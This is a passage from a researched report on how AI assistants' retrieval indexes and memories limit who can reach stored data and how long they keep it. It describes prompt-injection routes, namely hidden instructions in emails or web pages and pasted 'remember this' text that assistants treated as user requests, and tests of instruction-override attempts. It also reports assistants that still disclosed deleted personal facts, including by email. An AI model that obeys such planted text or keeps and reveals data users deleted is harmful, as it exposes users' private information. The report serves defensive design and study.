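An embedding search returns results regardless of who is asking, so a salesperson who asks about sick leave could receive a chunk of a colleague's disciplinary file. Scoping prevents this by limiting which stored items each request, person or project can reach. It applies before the model reads anything, so it does not depend on a model or classifier recognising hostile text.

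### From file permissions to filtered search

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the requirement as a formula. When user u asks question q, the search should return only

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here D is the whole collection, d is a document in it, θ is the minimum relevance score for returning a document, and P is the organisation's access policy. The second condition is harder to apply than the first because the permissions are kept in the system that holds the original file, and the index holds only a copy.

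Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how the company's engineers copied file permissions into a search index for a customer with highly sensitive documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company files. The connector reads each file's permissions along with its text. Because a file can inherit permissions from its folder or site, the connector works out the final list of people and groups who can read it. It stores this list in the index with the file's text, using permanent identity numbers since names and email addresses change. When an employee asks a question, the search returns only text whose list includes that employee or one of their groups.

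Suppose a finance director shares a takeover plan with four people, and the connector cuts the plan into 60 chunks. Each chunk carries those four people's identity numbers, so a salesperson outside the group gets nothing from the plan, even with a question that matches one of the chunks perfectly.

Cloud companies now sell versions of this. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes how Amazon's cloud service copies permissions for sites, libraries and single files, and works out which groups belong to other groups. The service identifies the person asking by email address, which Microsoft's engineers advise against. A new employee who is given a former employee's address might inherit that person's access. Microsoft says its own search service returns an error and no results if it cannot complete the permission check, instead of a partly filtered list.

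The software can also check permissions after the search, by fetching the best matches from the whole collection and discarding those the user may not see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this insufficient alone, because the database has already returned the forbidden chunk and one faulty filter would let it reach the model. Data can leak even when the filter works. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) showed that legitimate users of some widely used conventional databases could exploit filtering after the search to reconstruct hidden records, though it did not test assistants.

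Removing other tenants' chunks after the search also makes results worse in a large collection. (A tenant is a customer or group whose data must stay separate from others' data in the same system.) Arceo and Narsing had software fetch five times as many chunks as it needed and then remove other tenants' chunks. They measured how many of the five best permitted chunks remained.

| Chunks in the store | Share of the best permitted chunks found |
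|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

As the store grew, other tenants' chunks filled the shortlist, and the filter then removed nearly all of it. Databases that apply the permission condition during the search avoid this problem. An operator can also build a separate index for each role, but *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out that a chunk shared by ten roles then takes up ten times the space. For someone who is allowed to read most of the collection, searching everything and filtering afterwards is more efficient.

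Some researchers propose letting a language model decide who may see what, so that companies could describe roles in ordinary sentences. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons, where a wizard, for example, should not learn a cleric's healing spells. The test used 389 questions, 261 of which the system should have blocked. The best model decided correctly 85% of the time, compared with 91% for a fixed rule that matched roles to labels.

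The gap is wider for the most serious mistake, letting a forbidden question through. The published rates imply that the model-based system did this for about 9% of forbidden questions and the fixed rule for about 2%. Some of the fixed rule's failures happened because the language model already knew the game and answered without any retrieved document. The model could not answer questions about a company's unpublished files that way, so fixed rules probably have a larger advantage there.

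### When every check passes and the data still leaks

A fixed rule is only as reliable as the labels it uses. In *Context Kubernetes*, Mouzouni (2026) reports finding this in software he built to deliver company documents to AI agents under permission rules. He tested it on eight invented documents from a ten-person consulting firm. An agent working for a salesperson made 47 queries. It was allowed to see client and sales material but nothing from human resources or finance.

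In the first version, Mouzouni had not set which folder each connector should read. The sales connector therefore collected the whole repository, including the human resources policy, and labelled all of it as readable by sales staff. The permission software relied on these labels and sent forbidden content to the agent in 38 of the 47 queries. Seven separate tests had found no fault in the permission software because they supplied it with correct labels.

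Mouzouni published the experiment in April 2026, concluding that the system produced improvements, and corrected it in November. The table gives the corrected figures. Only 35 of the queries had a relevant document that a salesperson was allowed to read.

| | No permission checks | Checks, wrong labels | Checks, correct labels | Correct labels, client files added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that leaked (of 47) | 46 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
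| Queries with no result (of 47) | 0 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Answerable queries that reached a relevant, permitted document (of 35) | 34 | 32 | 21 | 28 |

Correct labels stopped the leak, but searches of the wrong department now found nothing useful, because each connector no longer held every file. The software searched only the department it predicted a query concerned, and its predictions were correct about 70% of the time. Letting the sales connector also read client files raised the number of successes from 21 to 28.

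The zero leak counts are weak evidence of how such a system would perform in a real company. Mouzouni counted leaks with the same table of roles and departments that the software used to block them, so correct labels made zero leaks inevitable. Some of the loss of useful answers was avoidable, because a company can check permissions without guessing the department, as Mouzouni's system does. On a larger set of 200 queries, a plain filter that searched everything and kept the three best permitted documents succeeded on 116 of 134 answerable queries, compared with 105 for Mouzouni's system. The filter still missed 18, so guessing explains only about 11 of the 29 that Mouzouni's system missed.

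Small numbers of wrong labels can matter in larger systems too. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites a study in which checks inside the database cut leaks between tenants from 0.2% of 1,000 queries to none, but it also cites defences that remained vulnerable when researchers corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels. A company can find such errors by querying the system as an ordinary employee and checking the results, which tests the connectors as well as the permission software.

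### Old permissions, open folders and powerful accounts

If a manager removes someone's access to a file in SharePoint, even a correctly copied permission stays out of date in the index until the connector next runs. Microsoft's engineers warn that the person may still see the document's content in the meantime. They suggest running the connector more often for sensitive files, or having SharePoint trigger an update when permissions change. Their customer accepted a known maximum delay.

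If the index records that the "Projects" group may read a file, the software also needs a current list of the group's members, including those in smaller groups inside it. AWS takes memberships from the data its connector last copied, so someone who left the team in the morning could still pass a check that afternoon. If the access rules themselves change, the operator may have to rewrite the labels on a huge number of chunks.

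Files that their owners shared too widely are a harder problem, because the permission check can work correctly and still let the wrong person see them. An employee may have opened a folder of salary reviews to the whole company years ago. Few people would have found it by browsing, but an assistant finds it as soon as someone asks what their manager earns. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 news report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot had discovered it could let them read human resources documents and chief executives' emails.

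The thorough remedy is to correct the permissions on the original files, which can take a large company a long time. Microsoft also offers a setting called Restricted Content Discovery that keeps a site's files out of search without changing who can open them. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* reports tests dated 18 May 2026 in which files on such a site did not turn up in Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for a user who had permission but had not used them recently, though they did for a user who had used them recently. The setting restores some of the obscurity that files had before assistants could search them, but it also hides useful files from people who are entitled to them.

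The connector's own account is another risk. It needs to read every file it copies, so many developers give it permission to read everything in the company. Microsoft's engineers call this a common mistake and recommend an account that can read a site only after an administrator approves it. A thief who takes over that account can then reach only the approved sites. Some agents also use a powerful account when answering questions. If an agent looks up records with its own permissions instead of the employee's, the employee can receive anything the agent can read, regardless of the labels on the original files.

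### Keeping tenants apart

Arceo and Narsing, who work at the software company Red Hat, tested separation between tenants in May 2026. They created three tenants, for finance, engineering and legal staff, and put 100 invented documents from each in a shared system. They varied whether the software checked permissions during retrieval, and whether the search and model calls ran on the tenant's own computer or on the operator's server. They sent each of the four combinations 300 questions aimed at another tenant's documents and 90 questions containing attempts to override the assistant's instructions. They counted a leak when at least one forbidden chunk came back.

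| Where the steps ran | Permission check | Leaks from ordinary questions | Leaks from attempts to override instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's computer | No | At least 98% | 80% |
| Tenant's computer | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Operator's server | No | At least 98% | 62% |
| Operator's server | Yes | 0% | 0% |

The high leak rates without a check are unsurprising, since the questions were requests for other tenants' documents and the search carried them out. The hostile questions failed against the check because it compared the identity of the person asking with the owner of each document, and the wording of a question could not change either.

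The check added about 19 milliseconds, mostly to confirm the user's identity with a login server. The model took three to seven seconds to answer, so no user would notice the delay. Running the steps on the operator's server added about three seconds to each answer and did not reduce leaks in the test compared with a check on the tenant's computer. Arceo and Narsing still recommend using the server, because a tenant who controls the computer could alter the software to skip the check. Their test did not include such a tenant.

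The zeros depend on Arceo and Narsing's assumptions that the login server always matches each user to the right tenant, that nobody alters the ownership labels after the connector attaches them, and that no insider or intruder controls the operator's server.

### Answers that several people will read

Most permission checks are based on what the person typing is allowed to see, which is the wrong test when other people will read the answer. For example, a finance director might ask an assistant to draft a reply to a supplier. Because the director is allowed to read the takeover plan, the search can put it in the model's context, and a detail from it can end up in the email even though the supplier has no right to see it. The supplier could also try to cause this by hiding instructions in the original message.

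Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose checking the access rights of everyone involved. When the assistant helps the director reply to the supplier, text may enter the model's context only if both people may read it. If the director copies in a lawyer, all three need access. When several people are writing a document, the software checks the rights of everyone who can read that document. If someone lacks access, the assistant must either ask the director for explicit consent or leave the text out.

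They reject filters on incoming messages and finished drafts as a substitute for the permission rule, because filters work only some of the time. A writer can also disguise a fact in a draft so that neither software nor a careful reader would notice it. The rule makes it unnecessary to inspect the draft, because a model cannot repeat a document it never received.

The rule is most limiting in correspondence with outsiders. A supplier can open almost none of a company's files, so an assistant drafting a reply would have almost nothing to draw on without asking for consent. A director asked for consent with every email may soon approve every request. Bhatt and colleagues argue for the rule by example and do not measure how often it would withhold something useful. Microsoft applies the same principle in Copilot Tuning, which trains models on a company's documents. Only people with permission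 to read all of the training documents can use the resulting model.

### One central index or a live search of each source

An assistant can work without its own index by passing each question to the mail system, file store and chat service when the employee asks it, using the employee's own login. Each source then applies its current permissions, and the assistant has no copied permission labels to keep up to date.

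Microsoft offers both designs for connecting Copilot to outside systems. Its synced connectors copy content into Microsoft's index, and its federated connectors fetch content live and cannot change it. Topedia's *Self-Serve Sync Connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (Preview)* describes a design in between, with connectors that copy only what each connected user may read and delete the copy when the user or an administrator disconnects them.

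A central index is likely to return results faster than a live search, because the software has prepared every document in advance and runs one search, while a live search has to wait for each source. Suppose an assistant queries six services and each responds promptly 95% of the time. All six respond promptly only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), so roughly one question in four will wait for a slow service or go ahead without it.

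The central index probably finds better material too. It scores every chunk with the same encoder, whereas six services return six lists ranked by different methods. Some of their search engines match only keywords and would miss a document that describes the same thing in other words. A live search is better for recent changes, since it includes edits made a minute ago.

| | Central index | Copy of each user's files | Live search |
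|---|---|---|---|
| When a change in permissions takes effect | After the next update | After the next update | At once |
| Speed | One prepared search | One prepared search | That of the slowest source |
| What someone who steals the assistant's storage finds | Text of every indexed document | Text that connected users could read | Login tokens, and text that remains in old chats |

Login tokens are digital passes that let the assistant act for each employee. Someone who steals them can also reach the employees' files, but must fetch the files from the original services, which may log the requests and limit their rate. The company can cancel stolen tokens, which it can't do with a copied index.

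Live search can also leak information. According to the white paper, file names, folder paths and short extracts can reach the assistant's operator even when the full file does not, and a file name can reveal the name of a secret project. In one of Microsoft's tests, a site's owner had limited access to groups that did not include the user. Claude told the user that it had found the file and gave a general summary based on search information. Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini gave no access.

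Microsoft compared its own product with its competitors' and used one prompt for each situation, so the results are weak evidence about which product is safer overall. All four products denied access to a file the user had no permission to read. The white paper does not cover speed or answer quality. It recommends that other companies' assistants fetch content live instead of copying it in bulk, although Microsoft's synced connectors copy other companies' content into its own index.

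A company can combine the designs by indexing manuals, policies and finished reports, which many employees need and which are unlikely to attract thieves, and leaving legal, medical and takeover files in their original systems for live search. The index, which is the easiest store to copy whole, would then not contain the documents whose theft would do the most damage.

### Separate memories for separate projects

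A personal memory store usually has one owner, so permission labels do little to protect it. Scoping instead divides the owner's memories by subject. For example, an assistant can keep a separate memory for each project so that a conversation in one cannot draw on the others.

If the traveller keeps one project for business trips and another for health, hidden instructions in a hotel page opened in the trips project might expose the July dates but could not expose a diagnosis in the health project. Separate projects also make facts harder to link. In the MemJoin experiments, a secret came out only when software combined several sessions, so it would stay hidden if those sessions belonged to different projects.

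Dividing memory into projects works only if it separates facts that are dangerous in combination. The travel dates, the home address for parcels and the fact that the traveller lives alone could all end up in the trips project, because each helps with planning a trip. The user has to sort conversations before knowing which facts will be dangerous together. Many people will not sort them at all and will leave everything in the general memory.

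Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude offer conversations without memory, which require less planning. If the software neither reads old memories nor saves new ones, a hostile page cannot steal stored facts or plant a false one for later. Paul's website, for example, could not have taken the facts it got from Claude. A hostile page can still influence the current conversation and take whatever the user types into it. The user also has to explain everything again, so the setting suits a single question about an unfamiliar website better than months of work.

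### Memories that stay with their audience

Some personal agents talk to other people on their owner's behalf, in group chats, emails and text messages. They can learn a fact in one conversation and repeat it in another. A separate memory for each contact would prevent this but would also keep the agent from using facts it could properly mention.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes attaching an audience to each memory, meaning the people who were present when the agent learned it. The agent may use the memory later only if everyone now present belongs to that audience:

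V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

V(C) is the set of people who can see conversation C, Aud(F) is the audience of fact F, and ⊆ means that every member of the first set is also in the second. The owner belongs to every audience.

Suppose the traveller mentions the Singapore trip in a group chat with two colleagues, Ana and Ben, and tells only Ana, in a private chat, about a job interview there. The agent takes part in both chats. The table shows which facts the agent could use later.

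| Who is present | The trip (audience: traveller, Ana, Ben) | The interview (audience: traveller, Ana) |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller alone | Yes | Yes |
| Traveller and Ana | Yes | Yes |
| Traveller and Ben | Yes | No |
| Traveller, Ana and Ben | Yes | No |
| Traveller and someone the software can't identify | No | No |

When the software cannot tell who is present, it uses only public facts. The agent takes the list of people from the messaging service, so text in a message cannot widen an audience. An attacker who plants a false memory in a chat with Ben can affect later conversations with Ben or with the traveller alone, but the memory won't appear in conversations that include Ana.

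In August 2026 Liu reported that no forbidden fact reached the model in 79 invented scenarios. Because the rule excludes such facts by definition, this test checks whether the software follows the rule, not how well it would resist attack. In September a second paper, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), tested whether the rule makes the search miss useful memories. It generated 10,000 invented histories of conversations among several people and compared several ways of choosing five memories for the model. The recall score is the share of useful, permitted memories that the search found, averaged over six questions per history.

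| Method | Contexts that contained a forbidden memory | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search everything, no scoping | 82% | 0.674 |
| Separate memory for each conversation | 0% | 0.740 |
| Search everything, then remove forbidden memories | 0% | 0.972 |
| Apply the audience rule before ranking | 0% | 0.972 |

The audience rule found more useful memories than unrestricted search. Liu had added facts about other people that resembled the right answer, and without scoping these took up some of the five results. On one type of question, unrestricted recall fell from 0.974 with no such facts to 0.616 with eight, while the audience rule stayed at 0.974. Separate memories did worse than the audience rule because they hid legitimate facts. For example, Ben's private chat could not use what the agent had said in front of him in the group.

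Removing forbidden memories after the search worked as well as the audience rule here, unlike in Arceo and Narsing's test with 50,000 chunks. The software first fetched 20 candidates, and the eight misleading facts never filled that list. A person with years of group chats might have far more than eight competing entries, and checking before the search would then be the better choice.

The second paper also extends the rule to summaries. A summary of several memories can be shown only to people who are in the audience of every one of them, so a summary that combines the trip and the interview can be shown only to the traveller and Ana. The background profiles that assistants build from a user's whole history would usually have only the owner as their audience, so an agent could use its fullest description of the owner only when nobody else was present.

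Liu had also predicted that unscoped memory would more often make the model answer with a fact about the wrong person. This happened in 7 of nearly 10,000 answers without scoping and in none with it, too few for the planned statistical test to confirm a difference. All the histories came from one generator, and the search matched keywords instead of embeddings. In real conversations, the results would also depend on how well the software identifies people. If two colleagues share a phone, or one person writes from three addresses, the agent may apply the right rule to the wrong list of people.

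The audience rule does not protect someone who only talks to an assistant alone, because every memory then has the same audience and the rule does not count a hostile web page as a person present. Liu's papers leave general defence against hidden instructions out of scope. To protect this user, the software would have to treat each website or outside tool as a possible reader, much as Bhatt and colleagues treat the recipient of an email.

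### Intruders who pass or avoid the checks

Someone who signs in with the finance director's stolen password has the director's access rights, so every check described here would pass, and the assistant would help the intruder find the most valuable files. Scoping limits the loss to what that one person could read. In a large company, this helps if the stolen account belongs to a junior employee, but it helps little if the account belongs to the director. Keeping a separate memory for each project doesn't protect the account if the intruder can open every project. Separating users from one another also doesn't stop theft through a user's own assistant, which is how the hostile tool took up to 80% of one user's records.

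Mouzouni proposes giving an agent fewer rights than the person it works for. In his prototype, the agent can draft an email but needs the user's approval through a separate channel, such as an authentication app on a phone, before sending it. An intruder who had stolen only the password could not approve the message. The prototype restricts the agent's actions but not what it can read, so the same intruder could still read everything the user's role allows.

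An intruder who reaches the database directly bypasses the permission checks. Permission labels are ordinary fields in the same records as the text, and they protect it only when a query filters on them. In the Lilli case, even perfect labels would only have shown an intruder which documents were most restricted, and the write access that CodeWall reported would have let the intruder change the labels.

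Checks that the database itself enforces give more protection, but only against accounts that the database restricts. An SQL injection flaw like Lilli's gives an intruder the application's own rights, which normally cover every employee's records. Developers can limit the damage by giving each part of the application a separate account. For example, a public page that records search terms doesn't need to read the documents.

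Putting each tenant's data in a separate database with its own password limits the loss further. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports 35 attempts to get into such databases through their login details. Two succeeded, and each exposed one tenant's data. The same break-in to a shared database would have exposed every tenant's data. Separate databases still share that risk if one administrator account can open them all.

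Separate databases suit a software company whose customers never share documents. They are much harder to use within one organisation, where an employee may belong to a department, two projects and a regional office, and each group may share files with the others. The organisation would have to copy shared files into several databases or search several for each question. Most organisations will keep ordinary files in one index with permission labels and use separate storage only for the few collections whose theft would do the most harm.

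## Keeping less and deleting it

Scoping limits who can reach a stored item, but an intruder who gets past the checks can still take it. Deleting the item protects it from any later break-in. Retention, which is how long an operator keeps data and everything derived from it, therefore limits what a thief can take.

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a central server has a 1% chance each year of a break-in that exposes everything on it. If the operator keeps an item for t years, the chance that a break-in exposes it is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. That is about 0.25% for three months, 1.5% for eighteen months and 9.6% for ten years. Shorter retention also reduces how much a single break-in exposes. For someone who has chatted for years, a three-month limit would expose three months of conversations instead of the eighteen months exposed under an eighteen-month limit.

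A retention limit gives less protection against an intruder who retains access. If the operator stores chats for three months, a thief who copies everything on the first day and keeps copying for a year ends up with fifteen months of chats. Deletion also does not remove copies a thief already has.

### What remains of a deleted conversation

Suppose the traveller tells ChatGPT about the Singapore trip, uploads an itinerary, lets it look up the hotel booking in Gmail, and deletes the conversation a week later. The table shows what happens to each copy, based on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* and memory help page.

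| Copy | What happens after the traveller deletes the chat |
|---|---|
| The conversation | Disappears from view at once; OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days |
| A saved memory of the trip | Stays until the traveller deletes it |
| A mention in the memory summary | The traveller has to remove it separately |
| The itinerary, if saved to the account's file library | Stays until the traveller deletes the file |
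| Text from Gmail inside the conversation | Goes with the conversation; the original email stays in Gmail |

OpenAI gives no separate deletion period for the chunks and embeddings that make old chats searchable. Many vector databases first mark a deleted record so that searches skip it, and remove it from the disk later. Until then, someone who copies the disk could still get the embedding, which can reveal much of a short text. Backups add another delay, and on business accounts OpenAI may keep a deleted library file in its backups for up to 30 more days. Nothing the traveller does in ChatGPT will affect the separate copy of the travel desk's email in the employer's retrieval index.

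Deleting a chat may not delete the memories made from it, depending on how the software creates them. Claude's older daily summary dropped a deleted conversation within 24 hours. Anthropic says the newer design saves topics separately and keeps them after the chat expires or the user deletes it, so users have to delete both the chat and the memory.

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses both designs. It keeps saved memories until the user deletes them. According to Microsoft, it removes details it has inferred from old chats within seven days, but only if the user deletes every chat that mentioned them.

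Deleting only the memory can also fail to remove the information. OpenAI says that if someone turns ChatGPT's memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references to a fact but leaves the original source in place.

### How long companies keep chats and memories

The table gives the main published rules for four assistants. The rules for ChatGPT and Claude are for personal accounts.

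| Assistant | Chats | Memories made from a deleted chat | Data that may stay longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Saved memories stay | Chats that OpenAI has separated from the account, or must keep for security or legal reasons |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Stay | Chats flagged for breaking the rules (two years); de-identified training data (up to five years) |
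| Gemini | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 or 36 months, or no limit | Gemini stops using the deleted chat; saved instructions stay | Chats that human reviewers have read (up to three years) |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Depends on the employer's policy | Saved memories stay; inferred details go within seven days | Memories, which the employer's deletion schedule does not cover |

The last column matters to anyone who deletes a chat because it was sensitive. Google separates reviewed chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but the contents of a chat can still identify its author, as the audit of ChatGPT memories found with the farmer in Saskatchewan. Claude's five-year period applies only if the user has allowed Anthropic to train models on their chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, deleting a chat keeps it out of future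 training but does not remove it from models already trained.

An administrator can set Microsoft Copilot chats to disappear after three months, but the memories that Copilot made from them remain in a hidden folder of each employee's mailbox. Microsoft says administrators can search for and delete these memories but cannot schedule their deletion or limit what kinds of information Copilot saves. The audit log does not record changes to memories.

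Turning memory off deletes stored information in some products but not others. In ChatGPT, turning off references to past chats schedules the remembered information for deletion within 30 days. Microsoft's work assistant also deletes its inferences after 30 days, but restores them if the user turns the setting back on within 30 days after the deletion. In the personal Copilot app that replaced an older version in August 2026, saved memories remain until the user deletes them, even if memory is off. Claude lets users pause memory, which keeps everything, or reset it, which permanently deletes everything.

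Temporary chats avoid most of this cleanup. ChatGPT doesn't create or update memories during one, although OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours. If a temporary chat sends data to an outside service, how long the data is kept there depends on that service's rules.

Rojas (2026) reported in the headline of *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* that ChatGPT's memory summary of a deleted chat can survive for 30 more days. OpenAI's help page does not support this. One of its 30-day periods covers logs of saved memories the user has already deleted, and the other covers information from past chats after the user turns that feature off. A saved memory has no time limit, so it can survive longer than the headline suggests. The article describes both periods correctly.

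### What five assistants kept and still disclosed

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, published in November, tested what happens on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app, whereas help pages describe what companies intend. They invented two people, each with 83 personal facts ranging from favourite foods to medical conditions, and chose unusual values that an assistant was unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026, they used software to hold about 3,800 conversations with the assistants, totalling around 6 million tokens.

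Some of the invented users mentioned their facts during ordinary tasks and never asked the assistant to remember anything. Others pasted in an email or document containing the facts and phrases such as "remember this", and asked for help with the text. The researchers then deleted the chats but left memory on. They looked at the memory settings, asked the assistant what it remembered, and asked about each fact by name. The table shows the share of the 83 facts that each method recovered after ordinary conversations. Some figures are calculated from the published differences.

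| Assistant | Listed in the memory settings | "What do you remember about me?" | Questions about each fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Average | 21% | 23% | 42% |

Jarin and colleagues write that visible memory showed about 20% less than the assistants had stored, a difference in percentage points. On average, the memory settings listed only half of the facts that the assistants gave when asked directly. Claude showed no such gap. Users of the other four assistants could not have deleted every stored fact one by one, because they could not see them all.

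Some of the hidden facts may have come from the deleted chats. OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves up to 30 days to finish deleting a chat, and the researchers waited only 48 hours. The same delay affects the main deletion test, in which they also deleted the memories and asked again. The next table shows how often answers to direct questions contained the right fact before and after they deleted the memories. The "before" figures for Replika are calculated from the published averages.

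| Assistant | Ordinary chats: before | Ordinary chats: after | Pasted text: before | Pasted text: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |

All five assistants disclosed some information after deletion. Gemini disclosed no facts from ordinary chats when asked directly, but 2.9% of its answers to more manipulative questions contained one. ChatGPT disclosed details that are hard to guess, including a history of ulcerative colitis, drug use and estrangement from parents. Replika disclosed self-harm and medical conditions.

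Copilot's results are difficult to explain by its design alone. Deleting memories barely changed its answers about facts from ordinary chats but removed nearly all the facts that came from pasted text. If deletion takes a variable time to spread through Microsoft's systems, the two tests may have run at different stages of that process. Jarin and colleagues do not investigate the difference.

The results show what a user might find two days after deleting everything, but not whether the data would have been gone by the end of the promised month. The study covered only two invented people and free accounts. It reported no results from accounts that had never received the facts, which would have shown how often an assistant guesses correctly. For Gemini, the researchers could not find the option described in Google's instructions for deleting all memories, so they deleted only the account's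 activity. Some of the products have also changed. Microsoft replaced its personal Copilot app in August, and Anthropic has moved users to a new version of Claude's memory.

Some assistants stored more when the chat included pasted text. The share of facts that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and Claude's share rose from 31.3% to 47.0%. Claude stored no names, phone numbers or other identifiers from ordinary chats, but it stored half of those in pasted text. The software apparently treated "remember this" in a copied email as a request from the user.

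The researchers also tested whether stored facts would leak by email. They tested only Gemini, with all its memory available, because no other assistant would send messages by itself. They counted a leak when a fact that nobody had mentioned in the conversation reached the recipient's inbox. This happened in 31.9% of tests, and 59 of the 83 facts leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and treatment after a miscarriage. Identifiers such as passport numbers mostly stayed private. The researchers designed the prompts to draw out particular facts, so the rate does not apply to ordinary emails.

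### Court orders and bankruptcy sales

Stored data can also leave a company's control without a break-in. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence. The order covered personal ChatGPT accounts and the Team plan, so chats that those users deleted were no longer erased within the usual 30 days. OpenAI's deletion policy makes an exception for data it is legally required to keep.

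The duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025, although OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. In November, the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

The preservation order did not affect business customers whose agreements said OpenAI would store nothing, because there were no logs to preserve. Anthropic offers similar agreements for its developer service, and by default deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Since 9 June 2026, however, Anthropic has kept all prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models, its most capable, for 30 days on every platform to support safety work, so a customer that wants no stored prompts has to use a different model.

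Bankruptcy can transfer users' data to a new owner. Character.AI, an AI companion chat service, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. User data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Adults who told a companion their secrets may now have to trust a company they did not choose. Encryption and permission checks do not prevent this, because the buyer also acquires the keys.

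### What the law requires

The GDPR requires an organisation to collect no more personal data than it needs for its purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. People can ask the organisation to erase their data, and it normally has a month to respond. It can refuse when it needs the data for a legal obligation or a legal claim. If it erases the data, it must also tell anyone it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. California's privacy law gives consumers a similar right to deletion, with its own exceptions.

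These duties are easier to apply to a memory store than to a trained model. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office that correcting or erasing data in a model "may not be possible without retraining the model". An operator can delete a memory like any ordinary record, provided it can find every copy. The researchers recommend that regulators treat assistants' memories as covered by existing rights and require operators to ensure that deleted information does not appear in later answers.

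It is less clear whether the GDPR covers embeddings. The law applies to any information relating to a person whom someone could identify by means reasonably likely to be used. An embedding stored beside a user's account number almost certainly meets this test, whether or not anyone can reconstruct the text, because it relates to a known person. An embedding with no account number is harder to classify. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that data stripped of names may be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the people concerned. Embedding inversion makes identification more realistic, since vec2text could recover names from short hospital notes.

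Regulators have said more about models than about embeddings. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. If regulators applied the same standard to embeddings of short personal texts, few would count as anonymous. California amended its privacy law to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. This could cover embeddings, though the law does not name them. An operator that erases a user's text but keeps the embedding is therefore taking a legal risk as well as a security one.

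Much of what a company's index holds, such as takeover plans and product designs, is mostly not personal data, so privacy law gives nobody the right to demand that the company delete it.

### Expiry dates, requests and automatic forgetting

An expiry date is the simplest way for an assistant to keep less without relying on users to delete things. Gemini does this for chats, with a default of 18 months. But a single period works badly for memories. The dates of the Singapore trip are of little use after July, while a nut allergy matters for life, and a user who has relied on the assistant to remember it may not notice when the entry is deleted. Different periods for different kinds of memory would fix this, but the software would have to classify each entry correctly.

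Expiry also limits the harm from planted memories. In the earlier invented example, a false entry had a 90% chance of entering the store and then a 20% chance of affecting each task, so the chance of harm over ten tasks was about 80%. If the entry expired after three tasks, the chance would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.8³), or about 44%. The same rule would also delete a genuine supplier's address after three tasks.

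An assistant could instead store only what the user asks it to. In the two audits of ChatGPT's saved memories, about 95% of entries followed no detectable request, so this rule would have removed nearly all of them. But users would have to know in advance what will be useful, and OpenAI's early saved-memory list missed much of what people mentioned in passing. The software also has to recognise a real request, since in the new audit a phrase in a pasted email could count as one. Claude applies a version of the rule to sensitive subjects such as health. It saves such details only for users who opt in, and shows a notice each time. Users who decline have to explain a condition again in every conversation where it matters.

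With automatic forgetting, software chooses what to delete, which saves the user effort but makes it hard to predict what will remain. Microsoft says Copilot may update or discard older details inferred from chats as it learns which are most helpful. Software that keeps the most helpful details may also keep the most sensitive ones, because a diagnosis affects more answers than a film preference. When ChatGPT rewrites a planned trip as a past one, the profile becomes more accurate but no smaller, although past travel dates are less useful to a burglar.

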